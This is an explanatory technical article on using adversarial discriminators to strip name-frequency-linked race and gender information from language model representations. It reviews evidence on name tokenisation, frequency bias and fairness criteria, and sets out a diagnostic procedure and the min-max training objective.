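# Adversarial training to remove frequency-linked group information from language model representations

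## What the method does and the ideas it rests on

Language models turn words into vectors, lists of numbers that they use in all later computation. The vectors for rare words differ systematically from those for common words, and names that are common in some social groups are rare in the text used to train models. A vector that contains information about how rare a name is can therefore also contain information about its bearer's social group. Adversarial training is one way to remove this information. Engineers train a second, smaller network to predict frequency or group membership from the vectors, and they train the language model to make those predictions inaccurate.

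Two job applicants could have the same degree, past employers and years of experience, and differ only in that one is named James and the other Jamal. *Unmasking the Mask* (2021), a study of social bias in language models, counts 491,860 occurrences of "James" and 6,292 of "Jamal", a ratio of about 78 to 1, in Wikipedia and BookCorpus, which together are roughly the text used to train Google's model BERT. Nothing in the two résumés justifies ranking one man above the other, but if software scores them with such a model, the names differ in how often they appeared in its training text as well as in spelling.

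### From a name to a vector

The first step is to cut the text into tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary. A subword tokeniser, the usual kind, keeps many frequent words whole and splits rarer ones into pieces. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, give the example of "Emily", which can enter a model as one token, and "Emilee", which enters as "Emi" and "lee". They ran first names from Florida's voter roll through 12 tokenisers. Among the 7,469 names with enough bearers and clear enough group labels, 47.2% of White-associated names were a single token in at least one tokeniser, against 17.6% of Black-associated names. A gap remained after they controlled for a name's length and for how common it is. (Common among Florida voters, that is. How often each name appears in the models' training text was something they couldn't observe, so training frequency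 may still explain part of the gap.)

Each token has an embedding, a vector that the model looks up in a table. The encoder is the stack of layers that mixes the embeddings of a whole text, so that the vector at each position depends on its neighbours. A vector inside that stack is a hidden state. "Representation" covers both embeddings and hidden states. A name that is one token has its own embedding, but a name split into three tokens has three embeddings that are also used in unrelated words. The encoder must combine those three to represent the name.

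Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are on a batch of examples. The gradient shows how much the loss would rise if each adjustable number in the model were increased slightly. Each training step adjusts these numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Common tokens get far more of these adjustments than rare ones, which is one reason to expect the embeddings of common and rare tokens to differ.

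### The discriminator and the attacker

A protected attribute is a property, such as gender, race or age, on which a decision should not depend. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) points out that deleting the attribute from the data does not remove all information about it, because other variables may correlate with it. A first name is a clear example of such a variable.

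The discriminator, or adversary, is a classifier that takes a representation as its input and predicts the protected attribute or, in the frequency version of the method, whether the word is rare. It trains alongside the model. Its own parameters move so as to lower its loss, $L_{\text{disc}}$, while the encoder's parameters move so as to lower

$$L_{\text{task}} - \lambda L_{\text{disc}}$$

The minus sign means that the encoder's loss falls when the discriminator's loss rises. The adversarial weight λ sets how much this effect counts relative to the task loss. At λ = 0, the discriminator has no effect on the encoder's training. When λ is very large, the easiest solution is to map every input to the same vector, which hides the attribute perfectly but makes the representation useless for anything else. Useful values of λ lie between these extremes.

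A discriminator that ends training at chance does not prove that the information has gone, since it was chasing an encoder that changed at every step. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, therefore freeze the encoder once training is over and train a new classifier, the attacker, on the vectors that come out of it. Leakage is how far the attacker beats chance on examples outside its training set. To give a sense of scale, they trained an ordinary classifier to sort tweets by sentiment, with no attempt at removal, and an attacker then recovered the author's race from its hidden states 64.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The leakage was 14.5 points, from a model whose task had nothing to do with race. (The race labels were themselves estimates from location and wording, so the attacker was partly detecting dialect.)

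### Two fairness criteria

Leakage is a fact about vectors. Applicants care about decisions, and two criteria for decisions recur in this literature. Demographic parity holds when each group receives a given prediction at the same rate. Writing $\hat{Y}=1$ for a place on the shortlist and $S$ for the group,

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=1)$$

Equal opportunity, introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), makes the same comparison only among people whose correct label is positive, here the qualified applicants. It relaxes equalized odds, a stricter condition from the same paper that also requires the groups to have equal rates of wrongful acceptance. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) recommends equal opportunity where false negatives are the greater worry, as they are for applicants a screener wrongly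 rejects.

The two criteria can give different results. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 60 are qualified in group A and 30 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Screener 1: share of all applicants shortlisted | 45 of 100 (45%) | 45 of 100 (45%) |
| Screener 1: share of qualified applicants shortlisted | 45 of 60 (75%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |
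| Screener 2: share of all applicants shortlisted | 48 of 100 (48%) | 24 of 100 (24%) |
| Screener 2: share of qualified applicants shortlisted | 48 of 60 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |

Screener 1 satisfies demographic parity but fails equal opportunity, because it reaches 45 in both groups by passing over 15 qualified people in A and shortlisting 15 unqualified people in B. Screener 2 satisfies equal opportunity but fails demographic parity. So would a screener that made no mistakes, since it would shortlist 60 people from A and 30 from B.

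Adversarial removal pushes toward demographic parity in particular, because if the representation is independent of the group, so is every decision computed from it. Equal opportunity does not follow in general. Elazar and Goldberg prove that zero leakage guarantees both criteria in their experiments, but they had balanced their data so that each task label and each group made up half of it. Where qualification rates differ between groups, complete removal must reduce accuracy somewhat, however well the training goes.

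### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than its use on text. Edwards and Storkey trace it to work by Schmidhuber in 1991, which trained the components of a representation to be unpredictable from one another. It became widely known through Goodfellow and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Networks*, where one network generates artificial samples and a discriminator learns to tell them from real data. Later that year Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, trained a discriminator to predict which kind of image a representation came from, so that a classifier trained on one kind, such as synthetic images, would still work on another. They also introduced gradient reversal, a layer that passes the vector forward unchanged and multiplies the discriminator's gradient by −λ on its way back to the encoder, which lets standard training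 software train the encoder and discriminator together. Edwards and Storkey then used census and hospital records and had the discriminator predict gender and race instead of image type. Researchers applied the method to text in 2018. Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018), in *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*, made the gender, age and location of review writers harder to recover with no loss of accuracy on the main task. Elazar and Goldberg's results were less encouraging, since their attackers still recovered part of what the discriminator had missed. Gong, He and colleagues (2018), in *FRAGE*, trained the discriminator to predict word frequency instead of a personal attribute.

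In the work described here, the adversary in "adversarial training" is a classifier applied to the model's internal vectors. Today the term probably more often refers to altering a model's inputs to cause errors, for example by swapping a few characters, and then training on the altered inputs to make the model robust. The method described here does not alter the inputs.

### T5 and training on several objectives

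The proposal to combine word frequency, social groups and a discriminator in one model comes from Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*. They counted first names in reconstructions of the training text of four models. In the reconstruction for Google's T5, the median white male name appears 163,014 times and the median Hispanic female name 13,149 times. In a single sentence, they suggest that models trained on multiple objectives, such as T5, might add an adversarial objective like the one in FRAGE, but they did not build or test this. *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* (Wolfe, 2022) withdrew the paper's result on how far a name's vector moves from its initial embedding across the model's layers because of a bug in the code, but the name counts do not depend on that code.

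*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) introduced T5, an encoder-decoder model. The encoder turns the input text into hidden states, which the decoder uses to generate the output one token at a time. The baseline version has 12 layers in the encoder and 12 in the decoder, vectors of 768 numbers and about 220 million parameters. Its vocabulary holds 32,000 word pieces. The model uses the same embedding table to represent the input and to score candidate words for the output, so changing a name's embedding alters both how the model processes the name and how likely it is to generate it.

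T5 was unusual because every task has the same form, with text as input and text as output. A short prefix specifies the task. Given "translate English to German: That is good.", the model should produce "Das ist gut." For a classification task, it writes the label as a word, such as "entailment", and for a similarity task, it writes the score as a string of characters, such as "2.6". Pre-training, the long first phase on raw web text, also uses this form. It drops 15% of the tokens from a passage, puts a marker where each missing stretch was, and trains the model to write out the missing text.

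Training one model on several objectives usually means adding up several losses, often with a separate output layer for each. T5 uses the same loss for every task, based on the probability the model gives the correct output text, so training it on several tasks only requires mixing their datasets. The tasks can still interfere with each other. For the same total number of training steps, Raffel and colleagues found that a single mixed training run scored 81.42 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, while pre-training followed by separate tuning on each task scored 83.28. On the harder SuperGLUE, the scores were 67.30 and 71.36, respectively. Tuning on each task after the mixed run recovered nearly all of the difference.

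A discriminator fits this scheme less neatly than the 2021 suggestion implies. It needs its own small network and labels, and its loss enters the encoder's objective with the opposite sign from the other losses, so it can't be added to the mixture the way another dataset can.

### What has to be true for the method to help

The argument for using the method on a résumé screener, or on anything else that makes decisions about people, is a chain of five claims:

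1. Representations encode how frequent a word is.
2. Names and terms tied to different groups differ in frequency.
3. The model uses that difference when it makes a decision.
4. Removing the information from the representation reduces the disparity between groups.
5. The loss in task performance is small enough to accept.

Any of these could fail while the others hold. The counts above support the second, at least for American first names. The third is the easiest to take for granted, but audits of recent models give good reason to test it.

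In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 language models 24,024 pairs of résumés, identical except for a distinctively White or distinctively Black name, and asked for a yes or no on whether to call the candidate. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, the rate of yes answers was 2.12 percentage points higher for White-coded names. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black-coded names. If rarity in the training text counted against a name in some fixed way, the gap should not change direction, since the rare names are presumably still rare. Gao and colleagues suspect that the change comes from the later stages of training, in which developers shape a model's behaviour, but the evidence for a trend over time is weak because only one model dates from 2023.

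Other audits broadly agree, with some complications. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tried 80 Indian first names on each résumé and found no overall difference in scores, although particular pairings of model and job may still show one. It also found that yes-or-no decisions often don't change when a candidate's qualifications do, which makes similar findings of "no gap" from such decisions somewhat less reassuring. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) offered models two equally qualified candidates and the option to abstain. Most models picked a candidate in more than 10% of cases where demographic cues were present.

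Nayeem and Rafiei compared single-token names with similar names that split into two or three tokens. In a hiring prompt, the single-token names were closer to words for competence at intermediate layers, but the split names were closer by the output layer. So a difference in the hidden states is evidence that a model could treat two names differently, but only weak evidence about which name it will disadvantage.

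Results in *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) complicate the fourth claim. An and Rudinger tested BERT on multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, swapping the names in them. Names from different racial groups produced different patterns of error even when each name was a single token, and names from the same group produced different patterns when their token counts differed. Token count is only a stand-in for frequency, but the results suggest that a discriminator trained on frequency alone would leave part of the racial difference in place.

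## Testing whether group information travels with frequency

How much group information adversarial training would leave depends on how much of the difference between groups' names is a difference in frequency. Engineers can measure this in an ordinary model before they train a discriminator, and the result can help them choose which label the discriminator should predict. Studies so far suggest that frequency explains some of the difference but leaves much of it unexplained, although the share varies with the model and what researchers measured.

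### How frequency gets into the vectors

Embeddings start out as random numbers, and because rare tokens get fewer adjustments in training, their input embeddings stay closer to where they started. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, isolated the effect of frequency by shuffling all the words of the English Wikipedia into random order. They then trained static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence, on the result. Shuffling keeps every word's count but destroys the information about which words belong together, so if embeddings recorded only meaning, any two words should come out about equally similar. Instead, similarity depended heavily on how frequent the two words were, in all 78 combinations of training settings. The directions in which the vectors varied most also tracked frequency, more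 clearly than in the unshuffled text. So rare words need not have anything in common for their vectors to differ from those of common words. (Gong and colleagues had seen rare and common words separate in translation models too, which is why they built FRAGE.)

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into training steps, may add to the effect. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) examines the output layer, where the model gives every token a probability of coming next. On most steps a rare token is not the right answer, and the gradient pushes its score down a little. When it is the right answer, the gradient pushes its score up hard. Plain gradient descent adds these pushes together, and they balance when the predicted probability equals the token's true frequency. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each push by a running average of the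 size of recent pushes. That average is largest just after the token appears and then fades, so Adam shrinks the big upward push and enlarges the small downward pushes that follow. As a result, the predicted probability settles below the token's true frequency.

For RMSProp, a simpler relative of Adam, and a token that arrives at long, regular intervals, Kar derives the ratio between the probability $p^*$ where training settles and the true frequency $q$:

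$$\frac{p^*}{q} \approx \frac{\kappa}{2\,(e^{\kappa/2}-1)}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1-\beta_2}{qB}$$

Here $B$ is the number of tokens in a batch and $\beta_2$ is the setting that controls how slowly old values fade from the running average. For a name that makes up one token in a million, with $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and 4,096 tokens per batch, κ is about 12, and the model settles on a probability about 1.4% of the correct one. With four million tokens per batch, κ is about 0.01 and the error is negligible. A smaller learning rate doesn't help, because it shrinks the upward and downward steps alike.

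Kar tested this on a small language model and synthetic text with known statistics. With Adam at $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the mean logarithm of predicted over true frequency for rare tokens was −2.72, which means the model typically gave them about 7% of the probability they should have had. At $\beta_2 = 0.999$ the figure was −0.06. Plain gradient descent, which in theory has no such bias, gave −0.22 because training had not quite finished, so smaller effects can't be detected. It is unclear whether this matters in large models. Pre-training batches now hold millions of tokens, which would limit the problem to extremely rare tokens. The problem is more likely to appear in fine-tuning with small batches.

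Hidden states also carry information about word frequency, in how widely a word's vectors spread. BERT gives a word a different vector in each sentence. In *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) measured the radius of the smallest sphere containing ten such vectors for each of 500 words, and found that it grew with the logarithm of the word's frequency (correlation 0.63). They also trained a classifier to identify a word from one of its vectors. It was more accurate on rare words, failing on 3% of cases for words with 100 to 1,000 occurrences and 40% for words with more than 10 million.

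Wolfe and Caliskan found the same pattern in names. They collected 1,000 sentences containing "Taylor" and substituted each of their other names, so that every name had identical contexts. The rarer the name, the more similar its vectors were across sentences, with a rank correlation as strong as −0.763. They described this as overfitting to the few contexts in which the model had met the name. The evidence for overfitting in particular came from the comparison with the initial embedding, but Wolfe later withdrew that comparison, so the explanation now has little support. The finding that a rarer name's vectors vary less between sentences still holds. On a résumé, it would mean that a rare name's vector reflects less of the surrounding text.

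### Which names are rare

Wolfe and Caliskan labelled 3,757 first names by race and gender, using mortgage and birth records to find the group that most people with each name belonged to. The table gives the median name count for each group in their reconstruction of C4, the web text used to pretrain T5.

| | Male names | Female names |
|---|---|---|
| White | 163,014 | 41,710 |
| Black | 125,743 | 16,843 |
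| Asian | 66,661 | 32,257 |
| Hispanic | 30,760 | 13,149 |

The median Black male name is about 77% as common as the median White male name and three times as common as the median White female name. James is 78 times as common as Jamal, a much larger gap than the one between the male medians. A discriminator that learned to recover frequency from these names would probably recover gender at least as much as race.

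Rarer names do not always have worse associations, either. In BERT, the rarer names of racial minorities were closer to unpleasant words (rank correlation between frequency and pleasantness 0.492). But for gender stereotypes, the common female names were the ones BERT associated more strongly with family than with career.

These scores come from the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. For a name $w$, a list $A$ of pleasant words and a list $B$ of unpleasant words, its core is the difference

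$$s(w) = \operatorname*{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \operatorname*{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

where cos is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and falls as they diverge. The trouble is that people use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place common words near common words. A rare name can therefore land near the unpleasant list even if nobody wrote anything unpleasant about the people who bear it.

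van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, found that this can account for most of an apparent result. From 1.12 billion tweets they produced a separate set of embeddings for each of 214 US metropolitan areas and scored each set for anti-Black bias with WEAT. They then compared the scores with five measures of racial animus in the same areas. Each row below gives the standardised coefficients under a different set of controls, and an asterisk marks p < 0.05.

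| Controls | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23* | 0.23* | −0.19* | −0.23* | −0.19* |
| Poverty, education, density and region | 0.22* | 0.14* | −0.10* | −0.18* | −0.12* |
| Black share of population | 0.12* | 0.16* | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Relative frequency of Black names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

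Controlling for ordinary social and economic variables barely changes the coefficient for implicit bias, while controlling for the frequency of Black names relative to White ones reduces it from 0.23 to 0.06. Frequency can also account for the three negative columns in the table. Areas with more racial resentment had lower scores for anti-Black bias, which is hard to explain if WEAT was measuring attitudes. Black names are more common in tweets from areas where more Black people live, and that alone would lower the score.

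The claim that frequency explains every one of these links seems a little too strong. The coefficient for segregation is −0.12 in each of the last three rows, and only its statistical significance changes. A coefficient of 0.06 is also compatible with a modest link that 214 areas are too few to detect. Still, these results are good reason not to use WEAT alone to decide whether a model treats a group's names badly.

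This study was observational, so the resampling experiments of Valentini and colleagues usefully complement it. They deleted random sentences containing "he" from Wikipedia until the word's count fell from about 12 million to as few as 10,000, kept the count of "she" almost unchanged, and retrained the embeddings. The deletions did not systematically change how the remaining text used "he". Yet with GloVe, a common embedding method, words such as "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess". Changing the frequencies of "European" and "poor" similarly distorted scores for ethnicity and wealth.

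### Comparing groups at equal frequency

Frequency can produce what looks like group bias. To find out whether it produces all of it, researchers have to hold frequency fixed, which is difficult when frequency and group are closely correlated. Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *Richer Countries and Richer Representations*, studied country names in BERT, where a country's count in the training text correlates at 0.82 with its gross domestic product. When they hid a country's name in a Wikipedia sentence, BERT filled it in correctly 42% of the time for frequent names and 26% for infrequent ones. BERT also distinguished poor countries less well. Haiti's vector had a similarity of at least 0.7 with the vectors of 59 other countries, compared with 21 for France.

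Frequency explained 38% of the variation in how many tokens a name splits into, but only 8% of the variation in a country's average similarity to the others. The second figure was still only 9% when every name appeared in identical sentences, so differences in context do not explain why it was low. Other causes could account for much of the remaining variation. Because frequency and national wealth have a correlation of 0.82, it is hard to separate the effect of frequency from the effects of other differences between rich and poor countries.

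An and Rudinger addressed a similar problem by choosing names that separate the factors. Their 686 names cover the combinations of race, gender and token count, with up to 30 names in each. For each name and each of 736 words, they recorded how often BERT chose a wrong answer when that answer contained the word. (For Nichelle, BERT did so in 183 of 5,457 cases with "violent".) They then compared each name's record with the average records of two groups and guessed that the name belonged to the closer one. Random guessing would be right half the time, but their guesses were right nearly every time for almost all pairs of groups, whether the two differed in race or only in token count.

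Results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 were weaker. An and Rudinger also fine-tuned BERT on a training set 16 times larger in which names from all the groups appeared equally often. The separation persisted, which suggests that it comes from pre-training. However, they controlled for the number of tokens in each name, not for how often the name appeared in the pre-training text, so single-token names from different groups may still have differed somewhat in frequency.

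Nayeem and Rafiei also used NameTrace, the framework behind the token figures given earlier, to control directly for how common a name is. They fitted a regression that included the name's count on Florida's voter roll, its length, its race label and its gender label. The odds that a Black-associated name was a single token were 0.42 times those for a comparable White-associated name, with a 95% interval of 0.36 to 0.50. If the White-associated name had an even chance of being a single token, the Black-associated one would have about a 30% chance. Some models share a tokeniser, so the 12 tokenisers amount to eight distinct ones.

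The raw shares of single-token names, 17.6% for Black-associated and 47.2% for White-associated names, imply an odds ratio of 0.24. The controls therefore close part of the gap but leave more than half of it on a logarithmic scale, though this is only a rough guide because odds ratios from different models aren't strictly comparable. After adjustment, the odds of being a single token were 0.47 times as high for Hispanic-associated names as for White-associated names, and 1.55 times as high for Asian-associated names. Male names had 3.36 times the odds of female names, a larger gap than any of the adjusted racial ones.

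The other part of NameTrace tests whether the split matters inside three models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-3B. Nayeem and Rafiei built 200 pairs of names. The two names in each pair had the same race and gender labels, but one was a single token in all three models and the other split into two or three. Within each of eight groups, they kept the 25 pairs with the lowest mismatch score, a weighted sum of the differences between the two names. The weights are 1 for the gap in log count, 0.25 for the gap in length, 0.25 for having different first letters, and 1.5 each for the differences in how strongly the names indicate their race and their gender. How strongly a name indicates a group is measured as the fraction of its bearers who belong to that group.

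Nayeem and Rafiei gave each model a short dossier followed by "In one adjective, Emily seems", or the same phrase with another name. They extracted the probabilities of a fixed list of adjectives at an intermediate layer and took a weighted sum, with weights such as +2.92 for "competent" and −2.50 for "unreliable" in the hiring task. They used half of the pairs to choose the adjectives and the layer, and the other half to test. Single-token names scored higher on all four tasks. The gap was 0.131 for promise in a fellowship application, 0.072 for competence in hiring, 0.059 for concern about a patient and 0.051 for trustworthiness in lending, and every interval excluded zero.

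The gaps behind these averages differed widely between models. In hiring, the gap was 0.200 in Qwen, 0.013 in Llama and 0.004 in Ministral, so Qwen accounted for more than 90% of the pooled result. In a wider set of eight models, 23 of the 32 combinations of model and task had a positive gap.

Both names in each pair belong to the same group, so the pairs test whether splitting a name matters when count and group are the same, not whether race matters at equal frequency. In some models, splitting does matter. Together with the regression, this result shows how group can affect a name's representation in a way that its count doesn't capture, because Black-associated names are split more often than equally common White-associated names, and split names have different hidden states. An and Rudinger's results are consistent with this. Frequency probably explains only part of the difference between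 groups.

### Whether outputs follow frequency

A signal at an intermediate layer may not survive to the output. In the hiring reversal mentioned earlier, the gap went from 0.072 to −0.100 across the three main NameTrace models. The clinical gap also reversed, from 0.059 to −0.213, while the lending gap stayed positive. Later layers can use this kind of information. When Nayeem and Rafiei pushed the two names' hidden states in opposite directions along a line such as incompetent to competent, the model's later choice between them shifted as expected in at least 195 of 200 pairs for every model. But that push was artificial, and the models' own processing reversed the natural gap in the hiring and clinical tasks.

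Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, compared how a name's popularity and racial association affect a model's choices. They gave small open models a sentence with a blank, for instance about someone attending a 20th high-school reunion, and two first names to choose from. They then fitted a regression to 300,000 answers, with popularity, race, gender and age as predictors. More popular names were more likely to be chosen in all five models, with log-odds coefficients from 0.03 to 0.58. Names more strongly associated with White people were more likely to be chosen in three models, with coefficients from 0.11 to 0.19, and slightly less likely in the other two. Popularity therefore had the more consistent effect, but race had a separate effect in some models. Token count seemed to make no difference.

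Gender affected the models' choices more than popularity or race did, but position had the largest effect. The models were 2.5 to 22 times as likely to pick whichever name came first. All the names were among the 500 most popular for their decade and gender in US birth records, so the results may not extend to rarer names.

Frequency also affects outputs in tasks that do not involve names. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten reward models, which score a chatbot's possible answers during its training. They asked for the greatest thing ever in one word and had each model score every token in its vocabulary. The models overvalued frequent tokens. They also gave very low scores to some references to identity groups, but Christian and colleagues suspect that this comes from training against harmful content, so it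 may be unrelated to the frequency effect. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) tests whether models can tell if one statement follows from another. Models did better when a pattern in word frequencies pointed to the correct answer and worse when it pointed away, and fine-tuning on such tasks strengthened the effect.

None of these studies tests every step from a group's rarity in the training text to a worse decision about its members. Anyone who wants to know whether rarity leads to worse decisions for a particular model and task would have to test that model on that task.

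### A diagnostic procedure

The first step is to count how often each name appears in the model's training text and take the logarithm of each count, since a difference between 100 and 1,000 occurrences probably matters more than one between 100,000 and 100,900. Many first names are also surnames or places, so it is important to check what else each count includes. If the groups' counts do not differ, frequency cannot carry the group information, and there is little point in testing further. A difference shows only that frequency could carry it.

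The training text is often unavailable, so word frequency has to be estimated from other sources. For XLNet, Wolfe and Caliskan counted names in Wikipedia and BookCorpus, although the model was also trained on three other collections. Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky approximated BERT's training text with a Wikipedia download from March 2020, well after BERT's release. Voter rolls and birth records are even less direct proxies, because they count people rather than mentions. In their study of country names, Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers publish word frequencies with their models, which would remove most of this problem.

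The next step is to match names across groups and compare the two sets of representations or outputs. The matching can use an adapted NameTrace mismatch score that pairs one name from each group and keeps the terms for count and length. The paired names should also have the same gender label and token count, and indicate their groups about equally strongly. A difference that persists between matched names is evidence of group information beyond frequency. If the difference disappears, that points to frequency (or to token count), but only if the unmatched names showed a difference to begin with.

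Matching names by frequency tends to pair unusually common names from one group with unusually rare names from the other, and these may be atypical in other ways, such as fame. In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) found that language models' continuations of "Donald is a" differed substantially from those for other names and were often more negative than average, apparently because of Donald Trump. Names with equal counts can differ in such associations, so a comparison needs many names.

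A regression can use all the names, including those without a match. Fit it twice, with $y_i$ as the score for name $i$ and $f_i$ as its count:

$$y_i = a_1 + g_1\,\text{group}_i + e_i$$

$$y_i = a_2 + g_2\,\text{group}_i + b \log f_i + u_i$$

If $g_2$ is much closer to zero than $g_1$, frequency accounts statistically for much of the gap. It helps to report the interval around $g_2$ as well as whether it is significant, and the segregation column above shows why. Adding token count in a third version shows how much of the remaining gap is associated with words being split into several tokens.

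A poor proxy makes the effect of frequency look too small and the effect of group too large. Suppose that frequency is the only cause of a gap, and that a share $r$ of the proxy's variation within each group reflects real differences in exposure, the rest being random error. The regression will then attribute only $r$ of the gap to frequency and the other $1-r$ to group. With $r = 0.7$, 30% of a gap caused entirely by frequency would be attributed to group. By the same crude arithmetic, $r$ would have to be about 0.4 for exposure to explain the whole tokenisation gap in the NameTrace odds. The voter roll may well be that poor a proxy. Its errors also need not be random. Florida has a large Hispanic population, so a Hispanic name can be common on its voter roll and still rare in English web text.

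The fourth step is to probe the frozen model for both labels by training one attacker to predict frequency from the representation and another to predict group. The attackers should be tested on names they did not train on, not just on new sentences, because otherwise they can succeed by memorising which names belong to which group. Every name should appear in the same sentences, as Wolfe and Caliskan did. Names that are split into several tokens need care, because averaging more token vectors tends to produce a shorter vector (the correlation between token count and vector length was −0.92 for country names in BERT). An attacker could then recover the token count from this effect of averaging alone.

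The key comparison is between the group attacker and a simple classifier whose only inputs are the name's count and its number of tokens. If the attacker does no better, the group information in the representation may be little more than frequency, and a discriminator trained on frequency has a good chance of removing it. If the attacker does clearly better, some group information would remain even if frequency were removed perfectly. Neither result shows that the model uses the information.

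The effect on decisions can be measured by swapping the names in the real task and recording the change in the output, preferably as a score or probability, since a yes-or-no answer can hide small shifts. A difference between groups whose names are equally frequent calls for a different remedy from a difference between frequent and rare names within one group. With enough computing power, it is also worth changing frequency directly. Zhou and colleagues trained BERT further on 1,000 sentences for each of 20 countries, which raised its accuracy on those countries by 13% and lowered it on the others by 3%. A similar test for names could train the model further on neutral sentences containing the rare names and then repeat the task. This gives the best evidence about cause, because it changes a name's frequency without changing whose name it is. If the decisions do not change in any of these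 tests, the task has no disparity for a discriminator to repair, even if an attacker can easily recover the group.

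## Writing the adversarial objective and training against it

When the diagnostic tests find a disparity, the next step is to write a loss that rewards doing the task without the group information. The formula is short, and most of the difficulty lies in training, because the formula assumes that the discriminator is always as accurate as possible, and real training only approximates this.

### The objective

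Let $x$ be a text, $y$ its task label (such as shortlist or reject) and $g$ the label to hide, which can be a social group or a frequency class. The encoder $E$, with parameters θ, turns the text into a representation $h = E_\theta(x)$. The task head $T$, with parameters ψ, is a small output network that turns $h$ into a probability for each task label. The discriminator $D$, with parameters φ, does the same for $g$. Over $N$ examples, each loss is a cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label:

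$$L_{\text{task}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log T_\psi(y_i \mid h_i), \qquad L_{\text{disc}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log D_\phi(g_i \mid h_i)$$

The training problem is then

$$\min_{\theta,\psi}\;\max_{\phi}\; L_{\text{task}} - \lambda L_{\text{disc}}$$

Maximising over φ trains the discriminator to be accurate. $L_{\text{disc}}$ has a minus sign in front of it, so the φ that maximises the whole expression minimises the discriminator's loss. Only θ affects both terms. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, look for a saddle point of this expression, where neither side can do better by changing only its own parameters.

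The discriminator's loss doesn't involve $y$, so texts with a known group but no task label can still contribute to it. The discriminator's input can also be something other than $h$. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018) gives it the model's prediction for demographic parity, and both the prediction and the correct label for equalized odds. When the discriminator has the correct label, the prediction helps it identify the group only by adding group information that the label doesn't provide.

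### What the objective approximates

The entropy $H(G)$ is the lowest cross-entropy anyone could reach knowing only how common each group is. For two equal groups it is log 2, about 0.693. The mutual information $I(Z;G)$ is the average amount by which seeing the representation lowers that uncertainty. (Capitals stand for quantities that vary across the dataset, and the representation is $Z$ here because $H$ already means entropy.) Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, show that the loss of the best possible discriminator equals the uncertainty that remains:

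$$\min_\phi L_{\text{disc}} = H(G \mid Z) = H(G) - I(Z;G)$$

The encoder cannot change $H(G)$, which depends only on the data, so raising the best discriminator's loss is the same as lowering the mutual information. If that loss reaches $H(G)$, the representation contains no information about the group, and no attacker can use it to predict the group better than by guessing.

Low mutual information also limits disparities in decisions. In *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) prove that low mutual information caps the demographic parity gap of any classifier that uses only the representation. Zhao and colleagues similarly prove that an attacker's error rate must be at least $H^*/(2\log_2(6/H^*))$, where $H^*$ is the remaining uncertainty about the group in bits. This second bound is loose, since with two equal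 groups and complete removal, $H^*$ is 1 and the formula gives a minimum error rate of 19%, while the true figure would be 50%.

An actual discriminator has a higher loss than the best possible one:

$$L_{\text{disc}} = H(G) - I(Z;G) + \text{KL}$$

The last term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and measures how far the discriminator's probabilities are from the true probability of each group given the representation. The encoder can therefore raise $L_{\text{disc}}$ either by removing group information or by moving it to where the current discriminator does not detect it, and the gradient does not distinguish between the two.

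If two groups are equal in size and the representation lets an ideal discriminator be 90% sure of each person's group, the lowest possible loss is 0.325 and the mutual information is 0.368. A discriminator that outputs 50% for everyone has a loss of 0.693, the same as if the group information had been completely removed, even though all of it is still there.

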